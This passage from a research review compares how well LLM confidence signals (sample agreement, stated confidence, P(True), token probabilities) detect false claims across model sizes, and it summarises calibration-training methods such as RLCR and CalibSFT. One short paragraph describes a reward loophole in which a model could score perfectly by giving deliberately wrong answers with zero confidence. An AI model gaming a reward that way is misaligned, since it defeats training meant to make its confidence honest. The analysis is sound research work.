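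The combination works well partly because two samples give a very coarse agreement score, which is 1 if they match and ½ if they differ. Most answers therefore tie, and stated confidence can separate them. When the samples match, an average confidence of 95% gives a combined score of 0.975, while 70% gives 0.85. Agreement and stated confidence were least correlated when there were few samples, which is also when combining them helped most. The exact weights hardly mattered, as long as both signals counted.

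Agreement was the weaker of the two signals on most tasks, even with eight samples. Long reasoning may be one cause. For gpt-oss-20b, with the same total number of tokens, agreement was markedly less informative when the model reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly. If a model has already considered several answers in one chain of thought, further samples may add less information.

The researchers also had the model read its finished reasoning in a second pass and rate it. This worked slightly better than asking for a confidence rating with the answer in some subjects and worse in others. Drawing a second sample was a better use of the extra computation.

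These scores are all for questions with a single short answer, mostly multiple choice, and they measure ranking rather than calibration. Stated confidence was weakest in law and history, where a single stated number had AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.64, and even eight samples with both signals reached only 0.68 and 0.72. This matters for fact-checking because recalling a date in Amelia Earhart's life is probably more like answering a history question than doing algebra, where a model can check its steps in a chain of thought.

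## Comparing the signals on the same long-form claims

You can check a long answer by drawing more samples or by asking the model about each claim, and which method works better may depend on the model's size. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, first posted in October 2024, tested both methods on the same claims from seven instruction-tuned models. It is the most direct evidence on how size affects which method works better, but it doesn't cover base models or raw token probabilities.

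### Five scores for each claim

The prompts came from three datasets. Bios has prompts for biographies of 500 people, some much better known than others. LongFact has 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and WildHallu has 7,917 entities taken from a million real conversations between users and chatbots. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked each claim.

To measure agreement, the researchers drew 20 more answers per prompt and had Llama 3 8B judge whether each one supported the claim. They tried both ways of scoring samples that omit a claim. To measure self-judgement, they asked the model that wrote the claim whether the claim was true, with or without naming the topic, and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The table gives AUROC for the three smallest models, in the order Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B.

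| Signal | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, omissions count against the claim | 0.83 / 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.83 |
| Agreement, omissions left out | 0.64 / 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.64 / 0.64 |
| P(True), claim alone | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.75 / 0.80 |
| P(True), with the topic | 0.75 / 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.80 / 0.81 |
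| Self-rating from 0 to 10 | 0.71 / 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.68 / 0.70 |

Ignoring samples that don't mention a claim lowered the AUROC of agreement by 0.17 to 0.19 in every case. Suppose a model invents a detail about Amelia Earhart's schooling, one of the 20 samples repeats it, and the other 19 don't mention her schooling. The score is 0.05 if omissions count against the claim and 1 if they are ignored. Other samples rarely contradict an invented detail because they usually don't mention it at all. Counting omissions also penalises true facts that most biographies leave out, but on these datasets that does much less harm than ignoring omissions.

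With omissions counted, agreement was the best signal in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Llama 3 8B on WildHallu, where P(True) with the topic did slightly better. P(True) with the topic beat the self-rating in all nine cases, by 0.03 to 0.15.

A signal can look better calibrated for whole answers than for single claims. For Mistral 7B's biographies, P(True) with the topic had an ECE of 0.25 on single claims. Comparing each biography's average score with its share of true claims gave an ECE of only 0.08. Scores that are too high and too low partly cancel out in an average, so the lower ECE doesn't help a reader find a specific error, such as a wrong date.

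The scores also depend on where a claim appears in an answer. Self-judgement fell steadily from start to end, while agreement was lowest in the middle. The researchers suggest that openings and closings contain general statements that recur in nearly every sample, such as that a person is famous. A claim can therefore have high agreement just because it is vague.

### Agreement loses its lead in two of three families

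For the larger models, the study reports only agreement (with omissions counted) and the self-rating. The table shows how their AUROC changes with size.

| Family | Dataset | Agreement | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B → 70B | Bios | 0.831 → 0.825 | 0.711 → 0.732 |
| | LongFact | 0.773 → 0.737 | 0.669 → 0.742 |
| | WildHallu | 0.820 → 0.783 | 0.798 → 0.812 |
| Mistral, 7B → 8x7B | Bios | 0.819 → 0.798 | 0.650 → 0.708 |
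| | LongFact | 0.801 → 0.763 | 0.679 → 0.726 |
| | WildHallu | 0.813 → 0.778 | 0.681 → 0.729 |
| Qwen2, 7B → 57B → 72B | Bios | 0.838 → 0.823 → 0.834 | 0.642 → 0.693 → 0.716 |
| | LongFact | 0.819 → 0.783 → 0.766 | 0.626 → 0.713 → 0.771 |
| | WildHallu | 0.825 → 0.817 → 0.777 | 0.704 → 0.772 → 0.792 |

Between the smallest and largest model in each family, agreement became a worse confidence signal and the self-rating became a better one on all three datasets. On LongFact and WildHallu, the self-rating overtook agreement for Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. On biographies, agreement was clearly better at every size.

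Agreement also remained the best signal for Mistral 8x7B and Qwen2 57B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, here about 13 or 14 billion. Which signal performs best may therefore depend on the number of active parameters, but two models are too few to establish this.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* summarises these results differently, reporting little difference in calibration between small and large models for agreement, and generally better calibration in large models for self-judgement. That is a fair summary of ECE. For agreement, ECE changed by less than 0.03 between the smallest and largest model in every family and dataset, but AUROC fell by 0.035 to 0.053 on LongFact and WildHallu, which the summary omits.

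The invented example below shows how this can happen. In both models, 90% of the claims with an agreement of 0.9 are true, as are 50% of the claims with an agreement of 0.5. The models differ only in how many claims they have at each agreement level.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with agreement 0.9 | 500 | 900 |
| Claims with agreement 0.5 | 500 | 100 |
| Share of claims that are true | 70% | 86% |
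| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Both models' scores are perfectly calibrated. The large model's Brier score is better because it has more claims that are nearly certain to be true. Its AUROC is worse because 90 of its 140 false claims have the high score, compared with 50 of the small model's 300. Similarly, in the real results, agreement's Brier score improved with size in all three families on all three datasets, while its AUROC fell.

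### How much of the change comes from better self-judgement

The researchers scored each model on its own claims, so some of the fall in agreement's AUROC may come from the composition effect, in which a larger model makes fewer of the easy errors. We can't correct for this because the study gives the share of true claims only for the three smallest models (40% to 50% in biographies and 63% to 70% on WildHallu).

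Comparing signals within one model is fairer because both signals rank the same claims. If the larger models' errors are harder to detect, that should usually lower the self-rating's AUROC too. But its AUROC rose with size, so the self-rating probably did improve.

In all nine combinations of family and dataset, P(True) with the topic had a higher AUROC in the smallest model than the self-rating had in the largest. On LongFact, for example, P(True) scored 0.779 for Qwen2 7B, while the self-rating scored 0.771 for Qwen2 72B. Small models may judge the truth of their claims roughly as well as large ones but be bad at turning that judgement into a number from 0 to 10. If so, larger models improve the rating more than the judgement behind it. This explanation is only a possibility, because the larger models' claims may also be harder to judge. Testing P(True) on the larger models would help settle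 it, and could make agreement look even weaker by comparison.

Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise. On LongFact, the self-rating led by only 0.005 for both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. The study reports no confidence intervals, and claims from the same answer aren't independent, so thousands of them carry less information than the same number of independent claims would. The gaps on WildHallu are more convincing, at 0.029 for Llama and 0.015 for Qwen. A cautious reading is that agreement led by a wide margin in the small models but no longer led on two of the datasets at about 70 billion parameters.

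### Combining agreement with self-judgement

Agreement and self-judgement often fail on different claims, so a combined score can work better than either alone. This table lists four Earhart claims with their agreement scores from the earlier example and invented self-ratings, which have been divided by 10.

| Claim | True? | Agreement | Self-rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was an aviator | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
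| She was born on July 24, 1897 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| She landed in Paris | no | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Harry Manning was her last navigator | no | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

Agreement ranks the false Paris claim above the true birth date, because many samples repeat the error and few mention the date. The self-rating ranks the false Manning claim above the birth date. Each signal alone has an AUROC of 0.75, and averaging the two signals gives an AUROC of 1.

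*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tests several ways of combining the scores. If A is the agreement and B the self-rating, the simplest is a weighted average:

C = α · A + (1 − α) · B

This treats scores of 0 and 1 the same as scores of 0.4 and 0.6 when α is one half, although the first pair disagrees completely. A method called AdjustedAlpha therefore changes the weight to α + γ · (B − A), where γ is a small constant such as 0.1. Multiplying this out gives

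C′ = C − γ · (A − B)²

so the method takes the weighted average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. With α at one half and γ at 0.1, scores of 0 and 1 now give 0.40, while 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.496.

The table shows AUROC and then ECE for Llama 3 8B.

| Score | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.831 / 0.100 | 0.773 / 0.085 | 0.820 / 0.111 |
| Self-rating | 0.711 / 0.268 | 0.669 / 0.035 | 0.798 / 0.053 |
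| Product of the two | 0.841 / 0.074 | 0.796 / 0.134 | 0.870 / 0.115 |
| Weighted average | 0.844 / 0.109 | 0.799 / 0.033 | 0.870 / 0.051 |
| AdjustedAlpha | 0.852 / 0.041 | 0.804 / 0.034 | 0.883 / 0.043 |

Every combination ranked the claims better than either signal alone. Tuning the weights on separate labelled data may explain some of the improvement in ECE. Simply multiplying the scores, which needs no tuning, achieved most of the ranking gain.

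The gain was largest on WildHallu, where the two signals were almost equally good. This suggests that combining them could help even more in the 70-billion-parameter models, where the signals perform similarly on two datasets. However, the study reports combinations only for the three smallest models. For Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, it combined agreement with P(True) and the topic. The weighted average raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03 over agreement alone, and the penalty for disagreement did not consistently improve ranking further.

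Combining two kinds of self-judgement didn't improve calibration. The two scores correlate more strongly with each other than with agreement, so the second adds little new information.

### Newer models on biographies and science questions

Bouchard and colleagues mainly compare ways of measuring agreement, but they also test stated confidence on the same claims. They had five newer models write biographies and answer 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. They measured agreement using ten extra samples, and stated confidence by having the model choose one of six phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

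| Model | Biographies: share true | Agreement AUROC | Stated AUROC | Science and geography: share true | Agreement AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
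| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Agreement performed better in all ten comparisons. This is consistent with the earlier results on biographies, but the science and geography results are inconsistent with the idea that self-judgement performs as well as agreement in stronger models.

Names and prices suggest that GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o mini and that Gemini 2.5 Pro is larger than Gemini 2.5 Flash. If so, these same-developer pairs allow a rough size comparison. Stated confidence was worse in the bigger model in all four comparisons, the opposite of the result for Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2. Agreement was also lower for the bigger model on biographies in both pairs. In the Gemini pair, the share of true claims hardly changed, so higher accuracy can't explain the drop. The bigger models' samples contained fewer different claims relative to the original answer,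 which could mean these models repeat their errors more often.

Differences in method might explain why stated confidence did worse here. Six phrases give more ties than an 11-point scale. The labels are also stricter, because a claim counts as false if the relevant Wikipedia article doesn't support it. This could favour agreement, since a well-known fact is likely to appear both in many samples and in the article, while an obscure true fact may appear in neither. The labels seem reasonably stable, since GPT-4o regraded samples of the claims and matched Gemini 2.5 Flash's original labels on 89% to 92% of them.

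Agreement also wasn't always better calibrated than stated confidence. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its agreement on both datasets (0.09 against 0.15 on biographies), although it was clearly worse at ranking claims. The same was true of Llama 4 Maverick on the science and geography questions, where the ECE was 0.06 for stated confidence and 0.17 for agreement. In these cases, a researcher who chose signals by ECE would pick the one that was worse at detecting errors.

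In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy did poorly on single claims, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.63. They had a model turn each claim into a question, sampled several answers and measured how much the answers varied. The main difficulty is that many claims don't lead to a question with one right answer. "Earhart was an aviator" might become "What did Earhart do for a living?", to which "writer" is also correct. A question such as "Was Earhart an aviator?" avoids this but gives away the answer.

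The study also suggests that agreement needs fewer than the 20 samples used in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*. Going from one extra sample to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Even an imperfect ranking is useful for editing. Dropping the lowest-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90, but made the biography much shorter.

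Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are now well behind the leading models, so these results may not describe current systems.

### A larger Llama on whole answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 error-detection methods on 17 datasets. GPT-4o mini labels each response as a whole, so the results don't apply directly to individual claims in a biography. They are useful here because the benchmark tests more signals on a small and a large model than the long-form studies do.

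The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on the five question-answering datasets they share. Agreement is based on how strongly five extra samples contradict the answer. For self-evaluation, the model judges whether its answer is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to that verdict. Token probability is averaged over the answer's tokens.

| Dataset | Agreement | Stated confidence | Self-evaluation | Token probability |
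|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.92 → 0.72 | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.79 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.76 → 0.68 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.80 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.82 → 0.80 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.72 → 0.66 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.68 → 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.62 → 0.66 |

Agreement fell on all five datasets, and for the 70-billion-parameter model it was the weakest of the four signals on each. On TriviaQA it fell by 0.20, while both kinds of self-judgement fell by 0.03 or less. This resembles the long-form results for Llama 3. Token probability also held up better than agreement on all five datasets, and it improved on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.

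The size of the effect depends on how agreement is measured. When it was measured by sentence similarity instead, agreement scored 0.78 on HaluEval-QA and 0.71 on ARC-Challenge for the 70-billion-parameter model, higher than the model's stated confidence on both. The two Llama models also come from different releases, so their tuning may differ as well as their size.

The fall on TriviaQA is far too large to be chance, but the changes on TruthfulQA could be noise. Li and colleagues give confidence intervals only for a model with 3 billion parameters, and these were about ±0.02 on TriviaQA and ±0.09 on TruthfulQA. The benchmark also uses the test set to choose whether a high or a low score counts as a warning, which can make a weak signal look better than it is.

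### Claim scores for short answers

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, also split answers into claims and take a weighted average of agreement and a second signal. The second signal is the claim's token probability for open models and stated confidence for closed models. The questions come from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, so the claims are from short answers. No two of the six models differ only in size.

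On TriviaQA, the best weight for agreement ranged from 0.3 for Mistral 7B to 1.0 for GPT-4o, which suggests that a weight chosen for one model may not suit another. At a weight of 1.0, GPT-4o's score is agreement alone. It had a lower ECE than the probability of the model's whole answer (0.006 versus 0.090) but a much worse AUROC (0.62 versus 0.77).

Abbasli and colleagues report that their method fails on TruthfulQA because models confidently state falsehoods. For GPT-4o, ECE rose to 0.41 and AUROC fell to 0.37, which is worse than guessing. But they also report an average error rate of only 0.2% among the answers kept as the confidence threshold is lowered, which suggests a different problem. With such a poor ranking, the error rate can be that low only if nearly all the answers count as correct. An ECE of 0.41 would then mean that GPT-4o's confidence was far too low, at around 0.6. The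 AUROC would be based on only a handful of errors, so it would be weak evidence about false premises.

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of 20,751 labelled claims in four languages for testing methods based on token probabilities. It includes the model's scores for 24 candidate tokens at each position, so researchers can test new methods, such as the later Kernel Token Contradiction, without generating the answers again. The four models that generated the answers are all instruction-tuned and have 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the benchmark is of little use for studying size and no use for studying tuning.

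The benchmark's answers average only 24.5 tokens, and a simple program splits them into claims at punctuation marks and common words such as "the" and "was". The splitting takes 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answers, but many of the pieces are fragments of about six tokens that make no sense alone. A researcher couldn't usefully ask a model whether such a fragment is true, so the benchmark isn't suited to comparing token probability with self-judgement.

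The quality check further reduced the average number of claims per answer, from about 5.3 to 4.3. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled every claim, and Dentan and colleagues kept an answer only if the two models agreed on all of its claims, so longer answers had more chances to fail. The biographies that Bouchard and colleagues studied averaged more than 20 claims each.

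## Training methods that preserve or restore the signals

Rewarding a model for sounding confident can make its confidence less reliable, while rewarding it for accurate confidence can make it more reliable. Researchers have proposed fixes for token probabilities, sampled answers and stated confidence, and most of them improve calibration. There is less evidence on whether they improve discrimination, partly because several of the studies don't report AUROC.

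### Rescaling token probabilities

The cheapest repair, temperature scaling, leaves the language model unchanged. It raises the probability of each answer option to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new p(option j) = p(j)^(1/T) / Σₖ p(k)^(1/T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities. The researcher picks the T that gives the lowest ECE on a set of labelled questions, then uses it on all new ones. Kadavath and colleagues' earlier correction of RLHF models used this kind of adjustment.

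A temperature of 4 exactly undoes the uniform fourth-power sharpening in the earlier examples, but no single temperature can undo tuning that sharpened the answer probabilities more for some questions than for others. The table shows both cases for two equal-sized groups of two-option questions. The model's most probable answer is right 90% of the time in group A and 70% in group B.

| | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | ECE | AUROC |
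|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Both groups sharpened | 0.9998 | 0.967 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Both sharpened, then T = 4 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Only B sharpened | 0.90 | 0.967 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Only B sharpened, then T = 4 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

When tuning sharpens only group B, the model gives more confidence to answers in group B than to those in group A, although group B's answers are wrong three times as often. Group A is calibrated at T = 1 and group B at T = 4, and any single temperature in between leaves an average calibration gap of at least 0.13. AUROC is 0.34 at every temperature because, with two options per question, changing T never reverses which of two answers has the higher confidence.

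Further training can change a model's confidence by different amounts on different questions. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models that had already been through RLHF or DPO. The training data was 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the correct letter as the target. This method, called calibration-aware fine-tuning, uses the ordinary prediction loss, which favours calibration. The table gives ECE on 2,000 new questions from the same sources and on questions from ARC-Challenge, which wasn't in the training data.

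| Model | Preference-tuned | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

Fine-tuning had the lowest ECE for all four models on the familiar sources. On ARC-Challenge, it clearly beat temperature scaling for two models and did slightly worse for the other two. But temperature scaling beat fine-tuning for all four models on the familiar sources by class-wise ECE, a stricter measure that covers the probability of every option, not only the chosen one. Fine-tuning's advantage is therefore real but smaller than the main figures suggest.

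It raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the familiar sources. A second version also trained the models on the text of the questions and added a penalty for miscalibration. Accuracy then rose by 17 to 23 points, a surprisingly large gain from 3,000 examples, but by only 2 to 8 points on ARC-Challenge. ECE was between 0.05 and 0.10 on the familiar sources, higher than with the simpler version. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the miscalibration penalty alone, the model's answers became random, with 25% accuracy and an ECE near zero.

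The study doesn't report AUROC, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning improved the ranking of answers. Fine-tuning can change this ranking, which temperature scaling cannot do for two-option questions.

### Keeping sampled answers varied

A higher temperature also makes samples more varied, but it can garble the text. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of a DPO model asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor. At normal temperature, the model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, the names varied more, but one story turned into non-words and fragments of code.

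Their method, Soft Preference Learning, changes the training objective instead. The KL penalty in standard preference tuning has two parts:

β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π, π_ref) − β · H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is low when the tuned model writes responses that the original model also finds likely. The entropy H(π) is high when its responses vary. Standard tuning gives both the same weight β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight α, so the model maximises

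average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The best policy is then the standard preference-tuning optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled. When α is twice β, this means taking the square root of each whole response's probability before rescaling. The effect is like applying a temperature to complete responses rather than to each word choice separately.

Slocum and colleagues tested their method on Mistral 7B by drawing 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. At equal quality, it produced more varied responses than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of three variety measures and three quality measures. Models trained with it also solved more of the hardest grade-school mathematics problems within 128 attempts, so the added variety wasn't only in style. Standard DPO did best on the easier problems.

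Slocum and colleagues didn't test whether outputs vary more where the model is likely to be wrong about a fact. Variation in a biography's adjectives or in the name of a doctor in a story doesn't help find false claims. They did find that token probabilities on MMLU and TruthfulQA were better calibrated than after DPO, but they measured this on multiple-choice letters and didn't use AUROC.

The formula also suggests that some of the variety will be misplaced. In the earlier Earhart example, where raters don't check her birthplace, standard tuning does not change the model's calibrated 70% for Atchison. Soft Preference Learning with α = 2β takes the square root of the odds and lowers the 70% to 60%, making the model underconfident. In the earlier example of a reward for correctness, where standard tuning raised a 70% answer to 99.2%, the same setting lowers the 99.2% only to 92%. A direct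 test would compare the AUROC of sampling agreement between a DPO model and a Soft Preference Learning model on the same factual questions.

### Why a Brier reward favours honesty

For stated confidence, developers can reward the number itself. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let p be the probability that it is right, and let c be the confidence the model states. With the negative Brier score −(c − z)² as the reward, the average reward is

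−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and the first is highest when c equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores −0.21 on average, stating 95% scores −0.27, and stating 100% scores −0.30.

Some penalties for error encourage overconfidence. Suppose a model states confidence c in an answer that has probability p of being correct, and the reward is −|c − z|, where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is −p + (2p − 1)c, which rises with c whenever p is above one half. The best policy for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct is therefore to claim 100% confidence.

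The Brier reward alone has a loophole, since a model could give deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of zero and score perfectly. A method called RLCR closes it by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = z − (c − z)²

The average is now p² − (c − p)², which is still highest when the model reports its confidence honestly (c = p). An honest model earns p², so it also gains by being right more often.

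### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues traced overconfidence to reward models that give higher rewards to responses with high confidence scores, and they tested two corrections that don't require knowing which answers are right. The first, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on pairs of responses with random confidence scores attached. The model learns to give a higher reward when the response people chose has a high confidence score and when the one they rejected has a low confidence score.

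The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and removes the confidence score from a response before rating it. If r is the rating, r̄ a running average of past ratings and s the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the final reward is

r + 2 · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

High confidence earns a bonus when the response is rated above average and a penalty when it is rated below average. This reward is linear in the confidence s, so the best choice is 1 if the response is likely to rate above average and 0 if it isn't. Unlike the Brier reward, it never makes an intermediate value such as 70% the best answer. A high rating is also only a rough proxy for truth.

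The table shows ECE and AUROC for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning.

| Dataset | Standard PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.88 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.53 |
| SciQ | 0.07 / 0.65 | 0.03 / 0.61 | 0.03 / 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 / 0.58 | 0.12 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.49 |
| Object counting | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.53 |
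| Professional knowledge | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.33 / 0.53 |

Both corrections lowered ECE on all six datasets. Average AUROC across the datasets was 0.55 with standard PPO, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.54 with PPO-C, which doesn't support Leng and colleagues' description of it as consistently higher. The corrections made the model less overconfident without noticeably improving how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

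### Confidence scores for each sentence of a long answer

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. It has two main versions. One uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, with a logarithmic reward that, like the Brier score, favours honest probabilities. The other uses DPO on pairs of answers that differ only in their confidence scores, which match the fact-check in the preferred answer and are random in the rejected one. DPO on ordinary preference data can produce overconfidence, but this version rewards only accurate confidence.

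The table gives results for Llama 3 8B when every method scored fixed texts, so changes in the claims couldn't affect the comparison. The first number is a version of ECE for graded labels, since a sentence can be partly true. The second is the Spearman correlation between confidence and factuality, which is 1 if the two rankings match. LUQ is a sampling method designed for long text.

| Method | WildHallu | Bios | PopQA |
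|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.221 / 0.134 | 0.253 / 0.108 | 0.221 / 0.183 |
| P(True), untrained | 0.236 / 0.158 | 0.286 / 0.173 | 0.243 / 0.231 |
| P(True), fine-tuned | 0.195 / 0.475 | 0.217 / 0.398 | 0.120 / 0.422 |
| Agreement with 10 extra samples | 0.243 / 0.478 | 0.265 / 0.588 | 0.216 / 0.568 |
| LUQ | 0.215 / 0.568 | 0.295 / 0.638 | 0.232 / 0.625 |
| LoVeC, SFT only | 0.152 / 0.511 | 0.258 / 0.560 | 0.259 / 0.527 |
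| LoVeC, GRPO | 0.025 / 0.570 | 0.042 / 0.647 | 0.062 / 0.628 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 0.050 / 0.604 | 0.073 / 0.656 | 0.017 / 0.631 |

LoVeC greatly improved both calibration and ranking over the model's untrained stated confidence. SFT produced most of the ranking gain, and GRPO and DPO produced the large improvement in calibration. LUQ ranked sentences almost as well as the finished LoVeC versions, but it was far worse calibrated and took about 20 times as long. Averaging LUQ's and LoVeC's scores raised the rank correlation by about another 0.05, so the two signals carry different information.

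The untrained baselines look suspiciously weak. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3 8B on claims from WildHallu, which is hard to reconcile with the rank correlation of 0.16 here. The studies use different prompts, units and metrics, but the signal may have needed less repair than the table suggests.

Zhang and colleagues report AUROC only for short TriviaQA answers, where they describe LoVeC as competitive with other methods. For long text, LoVeC gives each sentence one score, which can't show which claim is false when a sentence contains both true and false claims.

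### Confidence that barely responds to difficulty

A model trained with a reward for honest confidence can still be nearly as confident on hard questions as on easy ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, which uses such a reward, and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

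Both figures are differences in percentage points. Accuracy fell from 90.8% on MATH-500 to 51.75% on MinervaMath, which would be a relative fall of 43%. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, which was 0.075 on MATH-500 and 0.23 on MinervaMath. Confidence was therefore at least 83.3% on the first and at most 74.8% on the second. That is a relative fall of at least 10.2%, so the reported 9.7% must be in points.

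The cause lies partly in where training starts. Before any confidence training, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B all stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model actually writes. The push towards each number is

probability of writing it × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

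Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model states its confidence as either 0.95 or 0.50. The average reward is −0.25 for stating 0.50 and −0.45 for stating 0.95. Training's push towards 0.50 is 0.002 if the model writes 0.50 in 1% of its responses, and 0.032, or 16 times as strong, if it does so in 20% of them.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, which they call CalibSFT. The original model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence:

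target = ½ · share of the 50 responses that are right + ½ · (1 if this response is right, 0 if it is wrong)

If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, the correct ones get a confidence target of 0.8 and the incorrect ones 0.3, so the average is still 0.6. CalibSFT then selects the same number of examples for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence number from all the examples, but it learns the reasoning and answer only from the correct ones, so that it isn't trained to produce incorrect solutions.

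The table gives ECE and AUROC, averaged over eight mathematics test sets and eight covering general questions and reasoning. RLVR here rewards only correct answers.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.66 |
| RLVR | 0.32 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 / 0.82 | 0.31 / 0.69 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.61 |
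| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 / 0.86 | 0.18 / 0.71 |

RLVR and RLCR started from the same model and reached similar accuracy, but only RLCR, whose objective rewards honest confidence, substantially improved calibration and discrimination. CalibSFT alone improved calibration everywhere but worsened discrimination outside mathematics. Following it with RLCR produced better calibration and discrimination than RLCR alone.

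Running CalibSFT before RLCR also made confidence follow difficulty more closely. The correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96 across the eight mathematics sets and from 0.51 to 0.73 across the other eight. On TriviaQA, which is closer to fact-checking than mathematics is, adding CalibSFT cut ECE from 0.23 to 0.11 but left AUROC at 0.82, so confidence matched accuracy better but was no better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

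### Whether training uncovers a signal the model already has

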